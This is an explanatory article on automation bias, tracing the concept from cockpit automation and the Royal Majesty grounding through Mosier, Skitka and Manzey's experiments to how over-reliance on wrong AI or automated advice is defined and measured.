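# Automation bias in human-AI collaboration: its origins in aviation and its effects when AI advice is wrong

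## What automation bias is and how it is counted

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output in place of one's own search for information and one's own checks. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how pilots use cockpit automation. Researchers now look for it wherever people work with a decision aid, meaning any system that detects events for a person or recommends decisions. Examples include cockpit monitors, ship navigation displays, programs that analyze medical images, and language models.

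A shipping accident shows the pattern. On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty, on her way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Her officers thought she was about 17 miles from her actual position. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* of 1997, a letter to the Coast Guard, traces the error to the GPS receiver's antenna cable, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed. The autopilot could not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current, while the map display on the bridge looked exactly as before.

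The second officer, who had the last watch, had good evidence that the map was wrong. A buoy that should have marked the traffic lane never appeared. Lookouts reported tower lights, a flashing red light, and blue and white water ahead, where the lane should have had no shallows. He acknowledged these reports and did nothing. He also did not check the ship's Loran-C, a separate radio positioning system that he knew to be accurate in those waters. In the Board's words, the officers were "sailing the map display". The Board also blamed the design of the bridge equipment and the cruise line's training, so the officers' reliance on the map was one cause among several.

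### Three definitions

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who did much of the early work, defined automation bias as a tendency to use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". *On the Influence of Explainable AI on Automation Bias* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2022) still starts from this three-part definition.

An automated cue is anything the aid presents to a person, such as an alarm, a recommendation or a position on a map. Silence is also a cue if the person takes it to mean that nothing is wrong. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and usually gives a good answer, as copying a reliable aid does. In automation bias, this shortcut replaces the search for other information. On the Royal Majesty, that search would have meant checking the Loran-C, the chart and the second radar. An officer who read the map and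 then compared it with the Loran-C would have used the same cue without automation bias.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an error as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available. On their account, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly show otherwise is exhibiting automation bias, but a pilot who has no such evidence makes the same error without the bias. They would also exclude some errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, even when contradicting evidence is available.

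Jovchevski and colleagues then separate a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the aid without consulting readily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. The second officer showed both forms, since he never looked at the Loran-C and he carried on after hearing the lookouts. In other cases the record may not show which form occurred. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, an account from the plaintiff's side of a lawsuit, police relied on a face-recognition match to arrest Robert Dillon in August 2024. He lived five hours away, and a search of licence-plate-reader records found no trace of his car near the scene. If that account is right, whether the bias was weak or strong depends on what the officers had seen before the arrest.

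Recent writing on AI often uses a shorter definition. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) define the bias as "the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes over-reliance on automated outputs, but adds that people discount contradictory information. The shorter definition leaves out both the shortcut and the information search it replaces. It doesn't say how to judge when reliance is excessive, which could depend on the aid's overall reliability or on whether the advice was right in the case at hand. Romeo and Conti also use the term interchangeably with complacency, the habit of monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants.

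Many experimenters measure automation bias without trying to establish what a person was thinking. They count negative consultations, in which a person switches from a correct first judgement to a wrong final one after receiving wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues, in a 2012 review of medical studies, called the proportion of such switches the most rigorous measure of the bias, and Schemmer and colleagues follow them on this point.

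The same person's behaviour can meet some of these definitions and not others. Suppose a trainee correctly guesses that a tissue slide shows no tumour, then changes her answer after an AI wrongly reports one. She has no second test to consult and too little training to find the flaw by looking again. Her switch is a negative consultation, but it is not automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues understand it, because she had no contrary evidence that she could have used. Whether she over-relied depends on how over-reliance is measured. She accepted wrong advice, but if the AI is right 95% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, it is hard to call her reliance excessive.

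The Royal Majesty is the opposite case. The second officer closely fits Mosier and Skitka's definition, but his error does not count as a negative consultation because he never worked out the ship's position himself before looking at the map. Rates of automation bias from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing which definition each study used.

### Omission and commission errors

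Wrong or missing cues lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a pilot using autopilot may let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. A commission error is following an aid's wrong directive or recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a doctor may send a patient to surgery because an AI system wrongly reports cancer, even though the patient's file contains a clean biopsy result.

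*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, defines commission errors to include both following a directive without verifying it and following it despite contrary indications. The definition therefore covers both the weak and the strong form of the bias. A single accident can also involve both omission and commission errors. On the Royal Majesty, the omission error was that nobody noticed the GPS had changed mode, because no alarm on the bridge signalled the change. Keeping to the displayed track after the lookouts' reports was closer to a commission error.

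Authors differ on whether these errors are the bias or its result. In a 1998 paper that Jovchevski and colleagues quote, Mosier and her co-authors define automation bias as the errors themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, reproduces another of Mosier's formulations, in which the bias is a tendency that leads to the errors. The second definition is more useful because it includes people who have the tendency but have not yet made an error because of it.

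### Counting the switches

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease, Schemmer and colleagues define negative consultations by the correct answer, the person's first judgement, the advice, and the final judgement. The table below adds the opposite case, the positive consultation, in which a person changes a wrong first judgement to a correct final one after correct advice.

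| Correct answer | First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease | Disease | No disease | No disease | Negative consultation (omission error) |
| No disease | No disease | Disease | Disease | Negative consultation (commission error) |
| Disease | No disease | Disease | Disease | Positive consultation |
| No disease | Disease | No disease | No disease | Positive consultation |

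The omission error in the first row is defined more narrowly than the one in the cockpit. The doctor in that row had found the disease and then abandoned the diagnosis, whereas the pilot never noticed the altitude drifting. Skitka did not record participants' initial judgements in her simulated flights. She counted an omission error when a participant did not respond to an event that the aid had failed to announce.

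To fill in the second column, an experimenter has to record people's judgements before they see the advice. If a doctor sees a wrong recommendation straight away and gives the same wrong answer, she may have followed the advice or made the same mistake unaided, and her final answer doesn't show which. Comparison with a control group that works without the aid shows how much the aid changed the average score, but helpful and harmful changes can cancel out. If wrong advice makes ten answers wrong and right advice corrects ten others, the two groups will have the same average score, and the experimenter can detect the twenty changes only from a record of first judgements.

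This sequential design is now the usual one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used the sequential design. Four showed the advice together with the task, so at least two did both. The sequential design is less realistic, because at work the advice is often on the screen from the start. People who must first commit to an answer may also think harder than they otherwise would.

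An experiment in pathology shows how automation bias is counted. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), defines a negative consultation as a case where the expert's unaided estimate was right but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both wrong. Because exact estimates are rare, the researchers used a threshold to decide which were close enough to count as correct.

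Rosbach and colleagues report negative consultations at a rate of about 7%. A negative consultation is possible only when the AI is wrong and the expert was right alone. If the 7% is a share of all 560 aided estimates, the rate among estimates that meet those conditions would be higher. The two-week gap between readings can inflate the rate, because an expert who reads the same image twice may give two different answers with no AI involved. A change from a right answer to a wrong one would still count as a negative consultation if the AI was also wrong.

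Despite these switches, the experts performed better overall with the AI than without it. Both can be true because a count of negative consultations leaves out wrong estimates that the AI corrected, as well as estimates that moved closer to the truth without changing from wrong to right.

When the judgement is a number, researchers can also measure how far it moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice, where $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate:

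$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An expert who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it in full gives 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. A high weight of advice alone is not evidence of automation bias, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct.

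### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Reliance is what a person does with advice, while trust is an attitude towards the system that gives it. People sometimes rely on a system they distrust because they have to use it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice. The term is broader than negative consultation because it also covers people who had no view of their own before they saw the advice. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a doctor misses a disease, receives a correct alert and sticks to her first answer. The related term algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy merits, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

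Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case. A good average score does not meet this standard. Someone who accepts all the advice of an aid that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, because the person has not distinguished good advice from bad.

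All of this presupposes an aid that makes mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attach that condition explicitly: the bias leads to omission and commission errors "when decision aids are imperfect". A little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. The expected number of negative consultations in $N$ cases is

$$N \times e \times r \times s$$

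where $e$ is the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, $r$ is the share of those that the person would get right alone, and $s$ is the share of these in which the person switches. With 1,000 cases, an aid that is wrong in 10% of them, a person who would get 70% of those right, and a switch in 30% of the remainder, the result is 21. If $e$ is zero, so is the product, whatever the person's habits. Someone who copies a perfect aid without looking is still taking a shortcut in Mosier and Skitka's sense, but no error results, and an experiment that counts errors will not detect it.

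## How cockpit automation led to the concept

Computers had taken over much of an airline pilot's work before psychologists named automation bias. Pilots once controlled an aircraft by continuously moving the flight controls and throttles. In a modern transport aircraft, as Olson explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), the crew delegates most of this to automated systems, except during takeoff and, usually, landing. The crew sets targets and watches whether the aircraft meets them, which engineers call supervisory control.

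The flight management computer took over most of the navigation. The crew enters a route, and the computer calculates a fuel-efficient path and sends steering instructions to the autopilot. Other equipment, such as the engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS), took over the search for faults. EICAS monitors the engines and displays a message when it detects a problem. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes flight management computers that also diagnose malfunctions and recommend or carry out decisions. Such a system gives the pilot a conclusion as well as the readings behind it, so the pilot can act on the conclusion without looking at the readings.

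Airlines wanted this equipment because it saved fuel and let them fly without a navigator or a flight engineer, the crew member who monitored the engines and other systems. According to FlightGlobal, flying wide-bodied aircraft without a flight engineer was a vitally important aim at the time. Nobody planned the pilot's new job as a whole. According to *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a NASA paper, engineers automated parts of the flying task as technology allowed and left the rest to pilots.

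Olson reports that as the job changed, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to step in when they should have. This is partly because pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the readings they expect to change instead of scanning all of them, so they can miss something the computer does unexpectedly. For example, on some aircraft, entering a new landing runway makes the flight management computer delete all the altitude limits in force, and pilots often fail to notice because they have no reason to look. The computer also shows only a small part of its data at a time, so a pilot has to know that a piece of information matters and remember which page holds it.

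### What the early critics expected

Wiener and Curry (1980) raised many of these concerns two decades earlier in *Flight-Deck Automation*. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which Congress had made mandatory in 1974, with a sharp fall in crashes into terrain. But they doubted that automating more functions always made flying safer, and they suspected that cockpit automation had already gone beyond the optimal level.

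Wiener and Curry pointed out that warning systems are also a form of automation, since they do monitoring that a person would otherwise do. The number of warnings and caution alerts had grown from 188 on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747. Wiener and Curry saw the industry moving towards "smart" alarm systems that would suppress obvious false alarms and rank the others by importance. They worried that the logic of such a system might be too complicated for a pilot to check, which would lead to over-reliance. They also asked when crews treat a warning system as their main source of information instead of a backup, and when crews check that an alarm is valid. Researchers later studied both questions in the automation bias experiments.

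Wiener and Curry also suspected that a fairly reliable device could be more dangerous than an unreliable one. Crews expect an unreliable device to fail, and they become good at handling its failures. With a very reliable device, they seldom have to step in. A device in between may seem trustworthy but still fail often enough to catch them unprepared. Wiener and Curry considered this plausible but had no experiment to support it.

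Their evidence came mostly from accident and incident reports and from people in the industry. One airline's training manager wrote to say that good first officers had become inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. When these officers moved to the older 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double their training time on regular routes.

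An L-1011 was also involved in the best-known accident that Wiener and Curry discuss. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines crew broke off their approach to Miami to deal with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The autopilot was flying the aircraft at 2,000 feet. While the captain and first officer struggled to reassemble the light, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow spiral descent into the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, which Wiener and Curry summarise, found that the crew never noticed the loss of altitude, even though their instruments were working and an alert chimed in the cockpit. The crew left the altitude to the autopilot and missed its failure, which fits the pattern of an omission error. But the faulty light had also distracted them, so it is impossible to tell from this accident alone how much the automation contributed.

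Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a more general argument, mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people would struggle to do either. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

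Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and someone who has only been watching may lack a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also argued that if a computer works faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable.

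The operators Bainbridge describes fail to check the automation because they are unable to. Mosier and Skitka's concept of automation bias also covers people who could easily check but don't. To test for this, researchers needed situations in which people could easily see evidence that contradicted the automation.

### False engine fires

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared paper checklists with two kinds of electronic checklist in a simulated engine shutdown. Accident investigators had cited the improper use of checklists in several crashes, and an electronic checklist could keep track of skipped items. In the simulation, however, the automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist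 followed the advice, while 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same error.

Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same two percentages and attributes the higher one to crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition by itself. A quarter of the pilots without automated advice also made the mistake, so the emergency must have been confusing in itself. The 50-point difference is therefore a better measure of the aid's effect than the 75% that writers citing the study often lead with. The difference is still uncertain, because percentages this round could come from groups as small as four.

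The simulation also compared crews who used a checklist with crews who worked from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information both when they perform steps from memory and when they rely on a checklist to determine the state of the aircraft. Because a pilot who works from memory is not deferring to a computer, some of the effect may come from following a fixed routine, whether or not a machine supplies it.

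Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick next studied professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In their study, published in 1998, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers staged automation failures that could lead to both omission and commission errors. In one, EICAS gave a false warning of an engine fire.

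Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots still shut down an engine in response to the false message. In a questionnaire after the trial, they answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers contradict the argument that shutting down the engine was the cautious choice because ignoring a real fire could be worse than losing a healthy engine.

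False memories may explain part of this mismatch. When pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to recall cues that they would have expected but that had never appeared. A pilot who remembers a second sign of fire can sincerely believe that he followed his own rule, so investigators cannot rely on his account of whether he checked. False memories also make it hard to tell the weak form of the bias from the strong form, because pilots showing either might remember seeing confirmation.

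The researchers had also tried to reduce errors by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the same data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is weak evidence that feeling accountable prevents mistakes, because careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, and the researchers found the pattern only after the experiment was over.

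Jovchevski and colleagues point out that in the 1998 study the more experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Perhaps these pilots had learned from years of using reliable equipment to expect a warning whenever something was wrong, but they may also have differed from the others in age or training.

### The same task with and without an aid

To find out whether an aid causes omission errors, researchers had to compare people who had one with people doing the same task without one. Skitka describes such an experiment in her report to NASA, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it as the article *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999).

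Eighty undergraduates each worked alone at a computer with a screen in four parts. In one part, the student used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for the aircraft. This task demanded the most constant attention. In another, a square crossed a map, and the student pressed one of two buttons when the square reached a red or blue marker. A third part showed four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the matching button, or a reset button if three gauges entered their red zones together. After ten seconds without a response, the gauges returned to normal.

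Half of the students had a monitoring aid, which displayed event alerts and instructions in the fourth part of the screen. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the other instruments were always right. The other half worked without the aid.

After two five-minute practice runs, each student completed eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in total. The aid stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Skitka therefore describes it as 94% reliable in announcing events and 94% reliable in its instructions, although it handled 88% of events correctly overall.

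Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Both groups had the same gauges and map, so this is strong evidence that the aid itself made people less watchful.

Skitka's report also gives the aided group's accuracy on these six events as 65%, but its average of 2.44 misses implies 59%. Aviation Today's report on the 1999 article gives a 41% error rate, which matches the average. The 65% may be a mix-up with the commission errors, since students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, which is 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly half followed at least five. In every case, the gauge or map that contradicted the instruction was on the same screen.

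The unaided students were less watchful than their 3% miss rate suggests. They responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. Much of this gap may come from the scoring. Any response to the six unannounced events counted as noticing, even if the student pressed the wrong button, but responses to the ordinary events had to be correct. The lenient rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them.

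On average, the aided students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, well below the true 94%. Those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors. Skitka reports in her summary that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table of correlations contradicts this.

### Why the aided students still scored higher

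Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better on the task as a whole, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the students without it. Yet according to the abstract of the 1999 article, participants without automation "out-performed" those with a very but not perfectly reliable aid. This is true of the events that the aid failed to announce, but not of the whole task. Splitting Skitka's scores by type of event shows why.

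| What the aid did | Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6 (implied) |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka does not give the unaided group a separate score for the six events with wrong instructions. The group's total is consistent, within rounding, with full marks on those events. These students had no instructions to follow, so they could not make a commission error.

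The aided group gained about 11 points from correct announcements and lost about 6 when the aid failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction. Skitka notes that the group's overall accuracy almost exactly matched the aid's 88% reliability. They did not simply copy the aid, because they got about five of the 88 correctly announced events wrong and responded properly to between five and six of its 12 failures.

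These figures allow a rough estimate of how bad the aid could become before it stopped helping. It added about 0.127 points for each event it handled correctly and cost about 0.515 points for each event it got wrong. If $e$ is the share of events that the aid gets wrong, it improves the total score as long as

$$0.127(1-e) > 0.515e$$

This holds when $e$ is below about 20%. The estimate assumes that silences and wrong instructions are equally common, and that students would behave the same way with a worse aid. They would probably check a worse aid more often, which would raise the limit. The calculation also gives every error the same weight. In a real cockpit, shutting down a healthy engine is far more serious than reporting a position late, so an aid that raises the total score could still make a flight more dangerous.

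The aid did not reduce workload, although that is one of the usual reasons for automating a task. Students with the aid found the task just as difficult as those without it and reported the same effort. They were also no better at keeping the circle centred, so the aid had not freed enough attention to improve their flying.

The experiment is a limited guide to professional work because the students took part for course credit, had little practice and faced no real danger. But lack of training cannot fully explain commission errors, since professional pilots made them in the engine-fire simulation. The experiment also used only one level of reliability, so it could not test Wiener and Curry's guess about fairly reliable devices. The aid failed 12 times in a little over an hour, which gave students more chances to learn that it was fallible than people get with a more dependable system.

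Checking was also unusually easy, because students only had to glance at another part of the screen and knew in advance which source to believe. Someone who asks a language model to summarise a long report has no source that is always right, except perhaps the report itself, which she may have to read to find a mistake. The model can also give a persuasive explanation for its answer, while the students' aid only announced events and gave instructions. The students' error rates of 41% and 65% therefore cannot be used to predict how often people will accept wrong answers from AI.

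## Why people do not check: attention, trust and shared responsibility

The students in Skitka's experiment could have caught all six wrong instructions by glancing at another part of the screen, yet on average they followed about four. They may have pressed the button without looking at the gauges or the map, which Skitka calls a short-circuited analysis. Or they may have looked, noticed the conflict and followed the computer anyway, which she calls discounting.

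If people fail to look at contrary evidence, designers can put it where it is hard to miss. But showing people more evidence will not help if they discount what they see, and Skitka thought that remedies would then be "very, very difficult if not impossible to construct".

### Choosing between a computer and a gauge

Skitka tested whether people overlook information that conflicts with a computer's advice, or see it and discount it. In three studies, students read what a computer and a set of conflicting gauges showed and how often each was right, then chose which to follow. Because the students could not overlook the gauges, a general preference for the computer would have been evidence of discounting.

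In the aircraft study, 70 students imagined they were flying a plane with two engines when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer displayed a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of three reliability levels for the computer, three for the gauges, and a near or distant airport. In one version, the computer was right 50% of the time, the gauges were right 80% of the time, and the nearest airport was far away.

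Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. Both sources had the same range of reliability, so a student who preferred neither would average zero. The group averaged 0.01, so students chose the computer 50.5% of the time. The average was −0.01 in a second study, about a car with possible engine trouble (69 students), and 0.04 in a third, about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating (61 students). In the aircraft study, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and split about evenly when the two were equal. Skitka concluded that people in her simulated flights had made commission errors because they did not look.

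An average of zero could result from two opposite biases that cancel out, and individual scores in the aircraft study did cluster around −0.33 and +0.33. But these clusters may only reflect how students chose when the gauges and the computer were equally reliable, as they were in six choices. A student who always follows the more reliable source will score exactly −0.33 or +0.33 if she picks the gauges in all six of those choices or the computer in all six.

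A bigger weakness is that the students had nothing else to do, and the stated percentages prompted a comparison that a busy pilot might never make. The studies are good evidence that people do not generally consider computers better than gauges, but only indirect evidence about the simulated flights, because Skitka did not track where participants in those flights looked.

### A preference for action

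In the earlier experiments, the aid usually recommended an action while the gauges indicated that none was needed. Some commission errors might therefore come from a preference for acting, whatever the source of the advice. The aircraft study could not test this because both sources called for shutting down an engine, so Skitka designed the other two studies to test it. For half of the students in the car study, the computer reported a loss of oil pressure and recommended stopping while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing wrong. The reactor study used the same design, but the action was an emergency shutdown that could leave thousands of people without electricity for hours.

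In both studies, students tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act. In the reactor study, they chose to shut down the reactor in 68% of cases when the computer recommended it and in 69% when the gauges indicated it.

The preference also depended on what could go wrong. Students in the car study favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood but not in a dangerous one. In the reactor study, the preference for a shutdown was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. Skitka regards this as a bias because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But a careful person might make the same choice if ignoring a true warning would be far worse than acting on a false one.

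A preference for action can explain only some of the errors in the flight simulations. It may have contributed when pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, since the alternative was to leave the engine running. It cannot explain why pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, or why Skitka's students pressed one button when the gauges showed they should press another.

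### What operators looked at

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin recorded what people checked before they followed wrong advice. In their simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, an automated aid diagnoses each fault and the operator decides whether to accept the diagnosis. The readings needed to check the diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the computer can log each one the operator opens. Each reading then appears for ten seconds.

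In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the session, and 74% of the 23 engineering students followed it. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. They had also checked less on the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly. On those faults they opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, while the students who later caught the error opened 89%. This is much more direct evidence than the scenario studies provide that people follow wrong advice because they do not look at the information needed to check it.

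Two later experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) suggest that failing to check is not the only reason people follow wrong advice. In the first, 42 students used an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. In the second, 88 students received a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones, and half of them had already seen the aid fail once. The researchers had trained all the students to diagnose the faults by hand and warned them to check the aid. Even so, many of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it.

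| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had not opened all the readings needed | Of these, had opened them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bahner and colleagues | 74% of 23 | 80% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

In the first experiment, 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not too hard to identify.

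Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who opened everything and still followed the aid were "looking-but-not-seeing", carrying out the check as a routine without taking in the numbers. The timing also suggests that these students had not simply discounted the evidence. They moved through the readings at their normal pace, while students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit.

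To test this idea in the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five students who had opened every reading and still followed the aid, four could not correctly recall the evidence. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

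Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much too low. They may have misread the display, or they may have read it correctly and then remembered it in a way that fitted their decision, like the pilots who recalled signs of fire that had never appeared. Researchers cannot tell which happened by asking questions after the decision.

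Deliberately discounting contrary evidence therefore seems to be rare, as Skitka concluded, although five people are too few to say how rare. She also hoped that people would use contrary evidence once it was in front of them, but they do not always do so. Manzey and colleagues cite a study in which pilots looked at the display showing their autopilot's mode and still acted as if it were in a different one. They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on ice forming in flight, in which pilots followed wrong advice about where the ice was, even though the aircraft's handling, which a pilot can hardly avoid feeling, contradicted it.

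### A shared cause in attention

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately, the first in people who monitor an automatic process, such as an autopilot, and the second in people who receive automated advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both occur because people withdraw attention from the information that would reveal a failure.

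Their model begins with complacency potential, a person's tendency to be less attentive to a particular system. This tendency grows if the system is highly automated and works reliably and consistently. It also depends on the person, including how much she trusts automation and how confident she is in her own abilities.

Whether this tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation. An operator with one task and plenty of time may keep checking a system she trusts completely. If she also has manual tasks, they compete for her attention, and she is likely to neglect the system that seems to need it least. Fatigue and low motivation can have a similar effect. She may then open fewer readings, or open them without thinking about what they show.

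As long as the automation is right, an operator who does not check it saves effort and sees no harm, which encourages her to check even less next time. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey compare this loop to "learned carelessness", a term from earlier research. When the automation fails, an inattentive operator misses the problem or, if she is using a decision aid, accepts its wrong recommendation. If she discovers the failure, her trust drops and she starts to check again.

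The evidence on workload is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once. Rosbach and colleagues had pathology experts judge half of the images under time pressure. On those images, the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors, but they did not switch from right to wrong answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one study in which time pressure reduced reliance on automation, and others that found automation bias in people with only a single task. Competing tasks probably make the bias worse, but it can occur without them.

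The model also predicts that a longer record of correct advice should make people more complacent. Bahner and colleagues cite several studies in which highly and consistently reliable systems had this effect. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, however, the length of the record made no significant difference. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after twenty. Seeing a failure mattered more, as only 2 of the 44 students who had already experienced one followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Still, twenty correct diagnoses in two hours may not make people as complacent as years of working with reliable equipment.

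According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Their model helps explain why. After thousands of hours in which checking changed nothing, a pilot may not be looking for a failure, even if they are very good at recognising one.

Expertise offers some protection. Manzey and colleagues cite a study in which expert pilots paid more attention than novices to the cues that revealed a failure. In the pathology experiment, people with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates.

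### Trust

In the Parasuraman and Manzey model, trust is one of several things that reduce attention. Skitka's questionnaire gives some evidence of its effect. Students who believed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy also made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors.

In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid less reliable made fewer errors, but in her summary she writes that they made more. In the table, the students' estimates of the share of wrong instructions have a correlation of −0.35 with omission errors and −0.44 with commission errors. The correlations with their estimates of the number of missed events are also negative, but not statistically significant.

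The mix-up seems to arise because Skitka describes the estimated failure rate as a measure of "perceived system reliability", although a higher failure rate means lower reliability. Someone who read the negative correlations with that label in mind would draw the opposite conclusion. She may instead have converted the estimates into reliability scores before calculating the correlations, in which case the table is mislabelled and the summary is correct. The first explanation is more likely because it fits her other results. Students who thought the aid helped them made more errors, so it would be strange if those who thought it most reliable made fewer. Skitka calls her results "somewhat contradictory", but they do not contradict each other if the table is right.

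Even then, the correlation does not show that distrust prevents errors. The students answered the questions after the task. Those who had checked the gauges more often would have noticed more of the aid's failures, so checking could have caused their distrust.

Changes in trust also do not always bring changes in checking. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, one group saw the aid fail at the start of a two-hour session. Their trust fell sharply, then slowly recovered as the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses. But they kept checking throughout, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings on average, against 92.0% in a group that saw no early failure. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that a failure has a more lasting effect on what people do than on how much they say they trust the system. A survey of users' trust may therefore not reliably show whether they check.

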